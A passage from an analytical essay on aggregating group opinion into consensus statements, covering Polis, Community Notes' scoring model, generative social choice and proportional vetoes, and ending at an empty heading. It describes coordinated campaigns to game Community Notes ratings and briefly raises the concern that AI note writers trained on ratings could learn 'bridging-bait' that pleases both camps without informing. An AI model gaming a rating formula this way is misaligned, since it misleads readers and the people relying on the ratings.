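When a statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group, high approval in other groups cannot make up for low approval in one. A statement with 95% approval in one group and 50% in the other scores 50%, so it ranks below a statement with 65% approval in both. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, which would put the two statements in the opposite order.

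In this case, Konya and colleagues grouped people by identity rather than by votes, into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They worried that dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians would marginalize Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either group.

Each side first held a separate dialogue, partly to build enough trust for a joint one. In the joint dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously in their own language and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software predicted the missing votes. The team then picked the answers with the highest bridging scores, and language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed them into short statements. Representatives of all sides reviewed these statements. Finally, everyone voted on the finished statements, this time without predicted votes.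 Konya and colleagues considered this last vote critical because, without it, errors by the software or the experts could discredit the claim that the statements were common ground.

About 120 people took part in the joint phase. At least 90% of every side agreed with each of the five demands to world leaders, and the top-ranked demand was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% agreement. The message with the least agreement called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, so the process produced agreement on substantive political issues.

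We can infer little about Israelis and Palestinians in general from these numbers, because the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. Konya and colleagues also ran no controlled comparison, so we don't know how much the bridging formula contributed. A statement that 84% of every side accepts would also rank high in an ordinary count of approvals.

Konya and colleagues also worried that judging statements by their lowest approval rate in any group was unreliable. If organizers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, low predicted approval in one small group is enough to exclude a statement that people on both sides of the main divide support, and the prediction may be wrong. The researchers therefore kept a second set of answers that scored well under the model behind Community Notes, which needs no predefined groups.

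### Community Notes: helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik and colleagues introduced the scoring model in 2022, when the program was still called Birdwatch. Meta has since modeled its own program on it, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

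The model predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ stands for how favorable ratings are in general, and i_u for how generous the rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes i_n as the note's helpfulness beyond what raters' viewpoints and leniency explain. X relies mainly on i_n to decide whether to label a note helpful.

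The model has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It fits all the numbers to the ratings at once, with a penalty on large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for i_u and i_n and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. Explaining a rating by shared viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality, so a note earns a high i_n mainly from approval that viewpoint cannot account for.

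Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. For every rater μ and i_u add up to 0.3, and viewpoints are 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Ninety people on the left and ten on the right rate a note. Everyone on the left finds it helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful. To fit these ratings, i_n + f_n has to be 0.7 and i_n − f_n has to be −0.3. So f_n is 0.5 and i_n is only 0.2, even though 90% of raters found the note helpful. Another note, which 75% of each side finds helpful, gets an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.45. X shows a note when i_n reaches about 0.40, so it would publish the note with 75% approval and withhold the one with 90%. (The penalties, which this arithmetic leaves out, would shrink the numbers somewhat.)

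In this example, i_n is the equally weighted average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.3. If everyone on the left found a note helpful, it would need only 40% approval on the right to pass. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the rule as requiring high predicted ratings in both camps, which is roughly right, but a rule based on the average is easier to satisfy than one based on the lower of the two rates. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), f_n must also stay between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits how much one camp's enthusiasm can help a note.

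Accounts of the program agree on 0.40 as the threshold for showing a note but differ slightly on the threshold for labeling one unhelpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* puts it at −0.08, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) at −0.05. Notes that score between the helpful and unhelpful thresholds wait for more ratings, hidden from the general public, and most never get any further. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that having so many notes fail to earn that rating may discourage people from writing more.

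Language models now write some of the notes. X lets developers enroll accounts as AI note writers, which can search for eligible posts and propose notes. When it introduced these accounts in July 2025, X said it would show their notes only if people with different perspectives found them helpful, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, counts 27 enrolled AI accounts. With these accounts, the program resembles the Habermas Machine. In both, a generator writes and a separate formula selects, but the program's ratings come from people instead of an agreement predictor. X also expects developers to use the ratings to improve their systems. If developers train on the ratings directly, approval across viewpoints will become a literal training objective.

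### Redrawing the clusters

In the group of 100, we can again count ratings at or above a threshold as approvals, then choose the statement whose lowest approval rate across the clusters is highest. With a threshold of 6, S3 still wins, with 100%. Every other statement scores 0 because nobody in at least one cluster approves of it.

At a bar of 7, S3 loses all its approvals. Everyone in clusters A and B approves of S2 and nobody in C does, so no statement has support in all three clusters. But if we merge B and C into one cluster, 30 of its 45 members (67%) approve of S2 and it wins, although nobody has changed a rating.

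| Clusters (approval at a rating of 7) | Lowest approval rate for S2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100 | 85% | S2 |
| A with C; B alone | 79% | S2 |
| B with C; A alone | 67% | S2 |
| A with B; C alone | 0% | None |
| A, B and C separate | 0% | None |

With a single cluster, bridging is the same as counting approvals. With 100 clusters of one person each, a single refusal would bring a statement's score to 0, as under the worst-off rule. Whoever chooses the number of clusters therefore also decides how easily a few people can block a statement.

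K-means, a standard clustering method that Polis uses, would merge B and C if set to find two clusters in the ratings, even though B's ratings are closer to A's than to C's. The method minimizes the total squared distance between people and the center of their cluster. Because B and C are small, merging them leaves fewer people far from the center. Polis's own test would find three clusters here, since members of the same cluster rate everything identically. Real opinions vary more within clusters, and a method that merges small minorities could hide the objections that bridging is supposed to reveal.

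The clusters also depend on what people vote on. If most comments in a Polis conversation are about taxis, Polis will group people by their views on taxis. Moderators can write the opening comments and remove later ones, so they have some influence over the clusters even if they don't want it.

Community Notes needs no clusters, but someone has to choose how many dimensions of disagreement its model can use. X's standard model uses one, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* attributes to the wish to avoid overfitting (treating noise in the ratings as a pattern). *Two Fault Lines* refits the model with two dimensions to test whether a single axis describes the disagreements well enough. If raters divide over religion as well as politics, and the single axis covers only politics, a note that pleases the larger religious camp may look helpful in general, because the model has no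 term for religious viewpoint to account for that camp's support.

Small and colleagues would answer that participants in Polis define the dimensions themselves, through the comments they write and the votes they cast, whereas the author of a survey decides in advance what people can disagree about. This is a good reply to the suspicion that organizers will rig the divides, but it doesn't show that the divide that best explains the votes is the one that matters most. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. They add that bridging one divide may make another worse. Naming the sides in advance, as Konya and colleagues did, at least makes the choice visible, so that people can dispute it. (Rules that give guarantees to every coalition of sufficient size do without fixed clusters altogether.)

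### Power-sharing between unequal clusters

Members of small clusters have more influence on the lowest approval rate than members of large ones. One person in cluster C moves its approval rate by 6.7 points, while one person in A moves A's by 1.8. At a bar of 7, the 15 people in C block S2 even though the other 85 all approve of it, and a cluster of five could do the same. When clusters follow identity, the rule also breaks May's condition of anonymity, since a member of A and a member of C could change the result by trading votes.

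Bridging is hard to accept for someone who believes in one person, one vote, but it makes more sense as a form of power-sharing. The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries with deep religious or linguistic divisions, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, and argued that plain majority rule suits them badly because the same groups may lose every time. In the power-sharing democracies he described, the leaders of all the main groups govern together. Each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests and runs many of its own affairs, and public posts and money are divided roughly in proportion to group size. On this view, a minority has reason to accept a decision because its representatives took part in making it and could have stopped it.

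Konya and colleagues defend giving the sides equal weight on similar grounds. They expected more people from one side than from another and did not want to turn anyone away, but they had to assure each side that no other side could tilt the outcome. So they made all their final measures independent of turnout. When participants ranked the statements, for example, the team calculated each side's average score and then averaged the three. Small and colleagues likewise present their product formula as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

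This defense is persuasive in the Israeli–Palestinian case. Both are peoples with claims of their own, and few on either side would agree that the larger delegation should get its way. The defense is much weaker for clusters that software finds in a table of votes. The 15 members of C may be strangers with nothing in common beyond their answers to one question. They have no leaders who could bargain over the text or hold them to a bargain, and they can use their veto on trivial matters as well as vital ones. The formula includes the veto used in power-sharing but not the proportional shares and self-government that Lijphart thought should accompany it.

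Lijphart also preferred to let segments define themselves, for instance by forming parties, rather than have a constitution name them in advance. Polis comes closer to this than the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue did, although its participants don't choose their clusters either and may be surprised by who else is in them.

Polis's formula also gives slightly more weight to large clusters. If nobody in C agrees with a statement, the formula estimates C's approval at 1 in 17. If nobody in A, the larger cluster, agrees, the estimate is 1 in 57, which lowers the statement's score more. Because no estimate ever reaches 0, the formula can still pick a winner at a bar of 7. It picks S2, with a score of 0.06, whereas ranking by the lowest approval rate leaves every statement tied at 0.

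### Overlapping consensus, and claims that one side rejects

Bridging more loosely resembles Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A devout believer and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the believer because he thinks forced faith is worthless and the atheist because he thinks the state should not regulate belief. Similarly, a statement that wins approval in every cluster may do so for different reasons in each.

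Votes don't record people's reasons. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people support on moral grounds and would keep to even if they became more powerful, from a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. High approval in every cluster could reflect either one, or a text so vague that each side reads it differently. Rawls was concerned with the basic terms of political life, not with specific policies such as taxi regulation. He also counted only reasonable views, meaning those held by people willing to live with others on fair terms.

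Bridging has no such test, so an ugly statement may pass. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that some people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a statement expressing it would bridge the two. They suggest that designers may need extra constraints on what a system is allowed to bridge. A true or just statement may also fail. Suppose a town's records show that its buses skip the stops in one neighborhood, and people elsewhere refuse to believe it. A statement reporting the fact will get little approval in their cluster. A call for better buses everywhere will do well in all clusters, but it leaves out the neighborhood's complaint.

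Konya and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, writing that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so methods based only on agreement may favor the bland. They propose measuring how concrete a statement is and combining this with its bridging score. They also suggest having a language model write balanced packages, which might win approval as a whole even if their separate parts would not. This second idea looks more promising because, as in ordinary negotiation, a side can accept something it dislikes in exchange for something it wants. It would not help much with the buses, since the other neighborhoods would still be voting on a fact they deny.

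On Community Notes, withholding a note leaves the post without a correction, so people who reject an accurate note get their way by default. The low share of published notes doesn't tell us how often this happens, because notes also fail when they are poor or when too few people rate them. In defense of bridging, Ovadya and Thorburn say that approval from unexpected quarters is thought to go with accuracy and good faith. They concede, though, that bridging may be too neutral on its own where good information matters more than mutual understanding. They make a similar concession about conflict, noting the argument that even destructive conflict can drive social change. (Some political theorists go further and object to making agreement the aim at all.)

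A defender of bridging can also argue that a group statement only records what the group accepts, and that nobody has to take it as true. This defense is fair as long as readers understand the statement that way and people can publish their complaint elsewhere. It is less convincing if a council treats the call for better buses as the considered view of the whole town.

### Voting like the other side

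Members of a cluster can block a statement by rejecting it, without any deception, and on Community Notes they may also organize to do so. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post with an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but researchers found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

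The simplified model shows why such a campaign could work. A note that 80% of each side finds helpful has an i_n of 0.5. If approval on one side falls to 40%, i_n drops to 0.3 and X withdraws the note, even if it remains popular on the other side.

Getting a statement through takes more effort, because the approval has to look as if it came from opponents, which is possible when clusters are based on votes. Suppose 15 members of cluster A vote like members of C on other questions until the system places them in C. That cluster then has 30 members, and at a bar of 7 half of them approve of S2. The lowest approval rate for S2 in any cluster rises from 0 to 50%, and S2 wins. The 15 have to support positions they dislike along the way, but they give up little if they pick questions that don't matter to them.

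Researchers have started to study how well Community Notes withstands bias and manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran X's published code on simulated notes whose helpfulness was known, so that the algorithm's estimates could be checked, and found it vulnerable to both. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which examines coordinated manipulation, concentrates on the core model but lists several safeguards that X has added. X looks for cliques of people who rate the same notes, tries to predict which notes will lose their status, and holds back provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings. Results about the core model alone may therefore overstate the weakness of the full system.

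X also excludes raters whose ratings regularly conflict with the final outcome. This may remove honest dissenters as well as manipulators. *Auditing the Auditors* adds that people who rated a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if it is eventually labeled unhelpful. Raters who want to keep their influence then have some reason to guess a note's final label instead of giving their own opinion, which would make the ratings weaker evidence of agreement.

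Ovadya and Thorburn reply that people already use fake accounts against other ranking systems, and that similar defenses may work here. They don't claim to know whether bridging makes the problem better or worse. The answer depends partly on where the clusters come from. In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, nobody could change sides by voting differently, although someone could have given a false identity. When clusters are based on votes, participants can shape the divides themselves, but can also pretend to be on the other side of one.

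An AI note writer could exploit a bridging formula without any false votes. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, by analogy with clickbait. A model trained on ratings might learn which phrases please both camps and use them whether or not the note is informative. The formula uses only ratings, so it could not easily separate an uninformative note of this kind from a good one.

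## Proportional objectives: slates of statements and proportional vetoes

Ranking statements by their lowest approval rate across clusters gives the 15 people in cluster C as much power to block as the 55 in cluster A. Head-to-head voting gives the other 45 people no power once 55 agree. Proportional objectives fall between these two because they give groups influence that grows with their size. A mediator can propose a slate of several statements and give larger groups more places on it, or it can choose a single statement and let each group veto candidates in proportion to its size.

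### Filling a slate

Voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of options, such as the candidates in an election. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) seeks guarantees that also cover statements nobody has written yet. It first assumes that a language model answers certain queries perfectly, and proves what a procedure built on those answers would guarantee. It then tests how close a real model comes.

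The procedure uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, as the agreement predictor does in the Habermas Machine. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. This is the worst-off rule if r equals the size of the set, but if r is 1, only one person has to rate the statement highly.

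Suppose n people want a slate of k statements. The procedure searches for the statement that n/k of them would rate as highly as possible and adds it to the slate. It then sets aside the n/k people who like that statement most and repeats the search among the rest until the slate is full.

With a slate of three, each statement should serve 33 or 34 of the group's 100 members. Suppose the mediator can choose only among S1 to S5. S1 has the best 34th-highest rating, since 55 people rate it 10, so the mediator picks it first and assigns 34 members of cluster A to it. Among the remaining 66 people, S2 has the best 34th-highest rating, a 7, and the mediator assigns all of cluster B and three more members of A to it. The last 33 people are 18 members of A and all of C. They all rate S3 at least 6, while every other statement gets a 2 or less from some of them, so S3 is the third statement. Everyone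 is assigned a statement that they rate at least 6.

### Coverage without proportion

A simpler idea is to put each cluster's favorite statement on the slate, which gives S1, S4 and S5. This maximizes coverage, because everyone rates one of the three statements 10. But cluster A, with 55 people, gets only one place, the same as cluster C, with 15. Someone who saw only the slate couldn't tell that S1 has almost four times as many supporters as S5.

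Justified representation, an older condition from voting theory, requires only coverage. If at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the slate. Fish and colleagues give an example with three people and three places. Two people approve of the same two statements, and the third approves of two others. A slate with one of the pair's statements and both of the third person's satisfies the condition, although two thirds of the group get one third of the places. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe nine people who hold an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate that gives both opinions equal space covers everybody, but they call it "highly misleading".

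Fish and colleagues therefore introduced balanced justified representation. A slate satisfies it if there is a way to match every person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people (rounded up or down) for each statement, so that no group T, statement s and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

- T has at least n/k members.
- Every member of T rates s at θ or higher.
- Every member of T rates the statement she is matched to below θ.

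Here s can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written. Under plain justified representation, 55 people can all count as represented by the same statement. The balanced version matches people to statements in equal-sized groups, so one place on a slate of three represents at most 34 people.

For a slate this short, the condition still demands little. If the mediator puts forward S1, S4 and S5, it can match 34 members of A to S1, but it has to match the other 21 to statements that they rate 1 or 2. These 21 people have good reason to complain, but they are fewer than 34, so the slate passes. On a slate of six with two places for each cluster, the same 21 people would be enough, because n/k is then about 17, and the slate fails. With seven places, a slate that contains S1 four times, S4 twice and S5 once passes, and the shares are close to the clusters' sizes. (Fish and colleagues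 allow repeated statements.)

The number of places also determines which groups have a claim of their own. B, with 30 people, reaches n/k only if the slate has at least four places, and C, with 15, only if it has at least seven. Whoever sets k at three therefore decides that 30 people out of 100 are too few to have a claim to a place. On a slate of three, neither cluster is entitled to its favorite, and the procedure described above left out both S4 and S5.

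The definition uses a common rating θ because a stronger condition, under which a group could object whenever all its members preferred another statement, is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Fish and colleagues show this with six people who form two separate circles like the one among X, Y and Z. A slate of three statements has at most one from one of the circles, and two members of that circle will then always prefer the same alternative.

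The definition also depends only on how well a single statement represents each person, not on what she thinks of the rest of the slate. Suppose a slate has two places and the group has two people. Each person has a statement that fits her exactly, which she rates 3 and the other person rates 0. There are also two vaguer statements, which both people rate 2. If ratings add up across the slate, the vague pair is better, because it gives each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Balanced justified representation selects the two specific statements. Fish and colleagues prefer this because a slate of vague, inoffensive statements reveals little about what people think. This is a sensible choice for a summary of opinion. But if the group has to live with the whole slate, as with a party platform, a person might reasonably prefer two planks she can accept to one she loves and one she hates.

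### Word budgets and imperfect models

Boehmer and colleagues limit the slate's total length instead of its number of places. A group with a tenth of the people controls a tenth of the words. With a limit of 100 words, the group of 100 could have an S1 of 55 words, an S4 of 30 and an S5 of 15, which is exactly proportional and leaves everyone with a 10. This removes the sharp cutoff at n/k, but a small group now has to be brief. If C's position takes 40 words to explain, it won't fit in C's share, and unfamiliar positions often take longer to explain than familiar ones.

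They also work out what happens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be off by up to β points, the guarantee weakens by 2β. With errors of up to one point, for example, a group has a valid complaint only if another statement would raise every member's rating by more than two points. If the generator finds statements with only 80% of the best statement's support, a group has to be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can do better against errors in the ratings. The predictor that Fish and colleagues built from GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Because β has to cover the largest errors, the guarantee for that system would be rather weak.

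A model can also read only so many opinions at once. If it can read the opinions of only slightly fewer than n/k people at a time, no procedure can guarantee even plain justified representation, because the model may return only statements that please the people in the current batch and never one that everyone likes. Fish and colleagues consider this unlikely with real opinions, which tend to follow patterns. They prove that if the opinions have enough structure, random samples suffice, and their size need not grow with the population.

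### Trials with people and with a model

For a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024, matched to the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five sample statements. GPT-4o could write a statement for a given set of people but was poor at finding people who would agree on one, so the researchers used clustering to find such groups. The clusters therefore influenced which statements the model wrote, although they are not part of the guarantee.

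The slate had three statements in favor of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers showed the statements to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale.

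These are good results, but a much simpler method came close. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements in a single request, and 78 people put their match from this slate in the top two levels. Much of the success may come from offering five different positions on a familiar issue and giving each person the one that suits them. The simple slate did worse on proportionality. The largest group that preferred the same statement from the other slate, in the definition's sense, was nine people for the simple slate and five for the main one. Both are well below the 20 needed for a violation, but the test compared each slate only with the statements on the other, while the definition covers all possible statements.

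Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four alternatives on all four data sets. The ratings came from GPT-4o rather than from people, using a different method from the one that had helped to build the slates, and average scores were between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers take the weak correlation between the two methods as a sign that the evaluation is independent, but it could equally mean that at least one of the methods often misjudges what people would think.

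### A veto over a single statement

Sometimes a group needs one statement. For this case Chooi and colleagues turn to the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition T blocks a statement if there is a set of other candidates that every member of T prefers to it, and

share of candidates in the set > 1 − (size of T) / n.

A coalition with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of more than 70% of the candidate statements to it. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

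In the group of 100, each of the five candidates makes up 20% of the list, and only S2 survives.

| Statement | Coalition that blocks it | Candidates they all prefer | Share preferred | Share to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | B and C (45 people) | S2, S3, S4 | 60% | 55% |
| S2 | None | – | – | – |
| S3 | A and B (85 people) | S2 | 20% | 15% |
| S4 | A (55 people) | S1, S2, S3, S5 | 80% | 45% |
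| S5 | A (55 people) | S1, S2, S3 | 60% | 45% |

The following procedure finds a survivor without searching through coalitions. Each statement starts with 20 points, and each person in turn removes one point from the remaining statement she likes least. If C goes first, its 15 members remove 15 points from S1. B's members then remove all 20 points from S5, the last five from S1 and five from S3. Finally, A's members remove all 20 points from S4 and the last 15 from S3, and start on S2. When the last person's turn comes, S2 has one point left and every other statement has none. S2 also lasts longest if A goes first and C last.

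The veto core therefore rules out S1, the Schulze method's choice. It also rules out the insult in Chooi and colleagues' example. People who dislike the insult prefer the 99 neutral statements to it, so any coalition of them larger than 1% of the group can block it, even if a slight majority enjoys it. The veto core protects every set of people who happen to agree, not just the particular clusters that bridging protects.

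The proportional veto does not only protect minorities, however. Everyone rates S3 at 6, but A and B block it because they slightly prefer S2, so C gets a statement that its members rate 2. A coalition of 85 people has a very large veto, and the rule uses only the order of people's preferences, so it makes no difference that C loses four points while A gains one and B gains two. C cannot prevent this on its own, because 15 people are too few to veto even one of five candidates. They would need a list of at least seven candidates, which is also the number of places they needed on a slate.

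### The generator and the size of a veto

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace the share of candidates with the probability that the model would write one of them. They also require a coalition to exceed its threshold by a small margin, ε. The mediator has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. By the formula in their proof, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence require nearly 10,800 statements, compared with the Habermas Machine's sixteen per simulated election. The 10,800 is a worst-case figure, and far fewer were enough in their simulations.

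How often the generator repeats a statement now affects what each coalition can block, even if no one's preferences change. If it writes S1 twice in a list of six, the three statements that B and C prefer to S1 fall from 60% to 50% of the list. B and C can no longer block S1, so it joins S2 in the core. If it writes S1 four times in a list of eight, cluster A can block S2 by itself, because it prefers half of the list to S2 and needs only more than 45%. S1 is then the only statement left in the core.

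When a group is evenly split between two statements, the outcome depends only on the generator. Each half can block the other half's statement if the generator writes their own favorite more than 50% of the time. Without the margin ε, increasing how often the generator writes the first statement from 49% to 51% changes the only survivor from the second statement to the first. Chooi and colleagues use a case of this kind to show how many samples a mediator needs, but it also shows that the rule breaks a tie between people according to a model's tendencies. The insult example also works in reverse. If a badly trained generator wrote 99 insults for every neutral statement, a coalition of 2% who enjoyed the insults could block the neutral one.

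Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution determines how much influence a coalition deserves, and that it must be "broadly acceptable to the voters". They suggest using a language model that has not gone through the later stages of training, because such models seem more politically moderate, or fine-tuning one for the purpose. But moderation is a political position too, and a group that needs help finding common ground may not easily agree on a generator.

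They also suggest picking a member of the group at random and having the model answer from her perspective. This ties the distribution to the people, but it brings back majority rule in the group of 100. If each answer is the member's favorite, the model writes S1 55% of the time, and the 55 people in A can block everything else. Chooi and colleagues prove a related result for a generator that writes each statement in proportion to its total utility. If a majority ranks a statement first and that statement has more than half of the total utility, it is the only one that survives. They welcome this because it takes strength of preference into account. The result also means that the veto core protects a minority from a majority's favorite only when the generator's probability of writing that favorite is lower than the majority's share of the group.

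Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue more generally that such systems can give the language model control of the agenda, because nobody can see how it interprets a request for fair text. They build fairness into the writing process. A separate model represents each person and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of one), and the system combines these scores as it writes. A base model still proposes the tokens that the others score, so it keeps some control over the agenda, but less than before.

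Blair and Larson also offer a kind of proportionality that doesn't depend on how often the generator writes something. The system chooses among statements by lottery, and a group with 30% of the people has a claim to 30% of the probability. The lottery is fair if no group could use its share to make some of its members better off and none worse off. Maximizing the product of everyone's expected ratings always yields a fair lottery. In the group of 100, it gives S2 a 60% chance and S3 a 40% chance, and extra copies of S1 would change nothing. The expected ratings are 6.6 for A, 7.2 for B and 3.6 for C. But the draw leaves C with either a 6 or a 2, and a person with a 2 may find little comfort in the odds. When they need a single statement without a lottery, they fall back on the worst-off rule.

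### Mill's case for proportional representation

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for proportional shares in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought that winner-take-all elections could give a majority of the voters all of the representation, which is government by privilege rather than by equals. In an equal democracy, he argued, the majority and the minority would each have representatives in proportion to their numbers. He supported Thomas Hare's scheme, in which a candidate won a seat by collecting a fixed quota of votes from anywhere in the country. The quota was the number of votes divided by the number of seats, which is the n/k of justified representation.

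A slate does not decide what to do. If S1, S4 and S5 contradict each other, a town cannot adopt all three, so somebody still has to choose, and if cluster A also has a majority on the council, the town will probably get S1 anyway. Mill would have accepted this. He expected the elected assembly to decide by majority, and wanted minorities in it so that the majority would have to hear and answer them before outvoting them. A slate can do something similar when an assembly or council reads it before deciding. It then claims legitimacy because it represents people fairly, and the decision needs a separate justification. A slate is much less useful to a group that needs a common position, such as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who needed joint demands to put to world leaders.

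Another objection is that someone must decide which groups exist before anyone can hand out fair shares. Under Hare's scheme, voters formed their own constituencies by voting for the same candidate. Balanced justified representation and the veto core apply the same idea to statements. Any large enough set of people with enough in common can make a claim, even if nobody has named the group. I find this answer convincing as far as it goes, but some decisions about groups remain. The organizers decide who takes part, and in the abortion survey they chose to balance the sample by gender and past vote but not, for example, by religion. They also choose the number of places or words, which determines how small a group can be and still have a claim. And a minority whose members word their demands differently may not qualify, because the conditions apply only to people who would support the same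 statement.

Fish and colleagues add a safeguard against a model that overlooks such groups. Before adopting a slate, participants could vote on it alongside one another's statements. If any of these statements showed that a large enough group had been left out, that group would reject the slate. This gives participants the final decision, but they would have to read and rate many more texts.

### Consent and the status quo

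The veto comes from a different tradition. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a parliament should vote on public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and should require near-unanimity. Otherwise a majority could make the minority pay for things it did not want. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would agree to before knowing what the future votes would be about. The larger the majority a rule requires, the less often others can pass decisions that harm her, but the more time and bargaining each decision takes. She might therefore accept majority rule for minor matters and demand much broader agreement for those that could hurt her badly. In this tradition, a decision binds people because they agreed to it, or at least to the rule behind it.

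The proportional veto core gives people only a fraction of this protection. One person in 100 can block any statement under unanimity, but under a proportional veto she can block on her own only statements that she ranks below more than 99% of what the generator would write. If she dislikes the result, we can't say she consented to it in Wicksell's sense, but we can tell her that neither she nor any coalition she could have joined had a large enough veto to stop it.

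In return, the group avoids the usual bias of vetoes toward the status quo. If everyone has to agree to a change, those who do well under the present arrangement can hold out indefinitely. The proportional veto core always contains at least one statement when the list is finite, so a coalition cannot prevent a result. A coalition can also block "Leave things as they are" like any other statement.

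The generator can still give the status quo an advantage. In 1867, Mill asked the British Parliament to give women the vote. A model trained on that year's published opinion would rarely have written his proposal, so a small coalition that preferred everything else the model wrote could have blocked it, just as one can block the insult. The rule measures how unusual a statement is, and reformers' demands are often unusual at first.

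### Reasons to withhold consent

A statement's place in the veto core also doesn't show that anyone finds it acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line*. Each person ranks the options and marks those she consents to. The result is a set of options of any size, possibly empty, from which someone else later chooses. They propose three principles, which exclude an option if too few people consent to it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a decisively better option is available.

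Sufficient support means reaching a fixed threshold, such as half of the group. Minority protection uses a version of the proportional veto core in which nobody can help to block an option she consents to. This change is needed because the original core can select an option that nobody approves of when almost everyone approves of almost all the others. The third principle compares options two at a time, and a person who approves of both counts for neither. An option that everyone approves of therefore beats any option that somebody rejects.

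The principles can conflict, as they do in the group of 100 if we count a rating at or above some cutoff as consent.

| Consent from a rating of | Support from at least half | Minority protection | No decisively better option | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | S1, S2, S3 | S2, S3 | S3 | S3 |
| 7 | S1, S2 | S2 | S2 | S2 |
| 8 | S1 | S2 | S1 | None |

At a cutoff of 8, S1 is the only statement that half the group consents to, but B and C can block it. S2 is the only statement safe from a veto, and just 30 people consent to it.

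Dong and colleagues find similar conflicts in data from surveys and simulations. In all nine of their data sets from political elections, the adapted veto core let through a candidate whom fewer than half of the voters approved of. In 50 of 319 cases where people had judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question, a simple majority threshold let through an answer that a coalition could have blocked. It did the same in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a donated kidney. When some of the answers to an ethical question had everyone's approval, both rules usually also let through answers that did not.

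Their combined rule satisfies all three principles. It measures a coalition against the number of people who consent to an option, instead of against the whole group, and then removes options that lose to a better one. A minority of 20 in a group of 100 can then always veto 25% of the options instead of 20%, and a minority of 40 can veto 67% instead of 40%. But Moulin had shown that vetoes larger than a coalition's share of the group can exclude every option. This happens in the last row of the table, where the combined rule excludes all five statements. A group that uses the rule has to decide in advance what to do if no option survives, and carrying on as before would let the status quo win after all.

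## How much the objective changes the statement

In the group of 100, the Schulze method picks S1, the average picks S2 and the worst-off rule picks S3. But an invented example can be designed to make the rules disagree this much. If real groups get much the same statement under every rule, the choice between rules matters less in practice, however good the arguments for each.

### Three welfare functions and no difference

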